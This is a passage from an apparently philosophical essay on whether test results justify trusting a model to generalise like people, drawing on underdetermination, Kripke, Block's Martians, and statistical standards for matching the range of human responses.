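There is also a positive result for a stricter distance, which compares the logarithms of probabilities and so takes unlikely answers into account. If two models are within ε of each other by this distance, and some further conditions hold, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the representations. Dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, so this bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were about 1.55 apart, too far for the bound to be informative. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks tended to be closer in both outputs and representations, so larger models may do better than the theorem guarantees.

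These results are hard to apply to people, because participants do not report a probability for each of 50,000 words and nobody has shown that human judgements have the form the theorems assume. The theorems also cover only the last step of a model, and they can be used to infer the model's representations from its outputs, but not to predict its outputs on new inputs.

### Why people trust one another

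People also trust one another on finite evidence. An employer may hire someone after an hour's interview and expect them to behave sensibly in situations neither has thought about. If underdetermination were a reason never to trust a model, it would seem to be a reason never to trust a colleague either.

But the interview is only a small part of the employer's evidence. People have similar genes and bodies, and they grow up among other people who correct them. One person's behaviour in a new situation is therefore evidence of how another would behave, and every adult has watched many people in many situations. The contrast between children's similar grammars and the diverging BERT runs suggests that shared biology and development give people similar inductive biases. An argument based only on a finite test lacks this support.

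This premise is an empirical generalisation, so Goodman's riddle applies to it too, and it does not answer Kripke's sceptic. Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein the solution that a community may say someone means green by "green" once it has observed her use agree with its own in enough cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this practice as involving a community whose members respond uniformly, so a model may not qualify through agreement in enough cases alone. Shared biology and development, which a model lacks, help explain this uniformity among people.

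Block also relies on common sense and experiments on how people process information, not just conversation, to explain why he is so sure that people don't work like his machine. In another example, he imagines Martians who behave just like people. Psychologists then discover that the Martians' minds work quite differently from ours. Block says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent, which seems right. But he stipulates that their behaviour is indistinguishable from ours. If it had only matched ours so far, the discovery would be a good reason to test them further before relying on them in new situations.

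Some facts about models could partly replace the missing premise. Copies of one model have identical weights, so a test of one copy is a test of all of them. No two people are that alike, but the similarity between copies doesn't show that the model resembles people, and if one copy is wrong about fog, so is every other. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and developers often train them further on human judgements. They therefore share part of people's environment, which is a reason to expect them to agree with people on matters that people often write about. That reason is weaker where the text is sparse, because the model's own inductive bias matters more there.

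If successive models trained in the same way kept agreeing with people on new kinds of cases, that track record would also support trust in the next such model, much as experience of other people supports trust in a stranger. The studies of transfer so far are too few, and their results too mixed, to provide such a record. Certainty is the wrong standard for models, since no person meets it, but that doesn't show that a test score justifies as much trust in a model as the same score would in a person.

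### Falling within the range of human responses

People share the same biology but still name blurry pictures differently, and they disagree more about what is fair or polite. There is often no single human answer for a model to match, so "generalises like people" has to mean that the model's responses fall within the range of human responses.

Checking each answer separately can miss an unusual combination of answers. Suppose that on each of ten pictures 80% of people say "cat" and 20% say "dog". A model that says "dog" all ten times never gives an unusual answer. But if people's answers to the ten pictures are independent, only about one person in ten million would give the same ten.

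A more sensible standard is that the model reach the human ceiling, which is 68% agreement for these pictures. A model that always says "cat" passes, while one that always says "dog" fails because it agrees with a randomly chosen person on only 20% of them. Requiring that some person would give exactly the same responses throughout is too strict. Practically nobody would say "cat" for all of a hundred such pictures, so a model that did would fail even though it followed the majority.

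Researchers also have to estimate the range of human answers from a finite number of people. If 20 people all call a picture a cat, up to 14% of people could still call it something else, at 95% confidence. A model that labels it "dog" may therefore still be within the human range, so a test needs many people for each case as well as many cases. The range also tends to widen as inputs become stranger. When people can only guess at a patch of noise, almost any label falls within the range, and the model's answer is little evidence of whether it generalises as they do.
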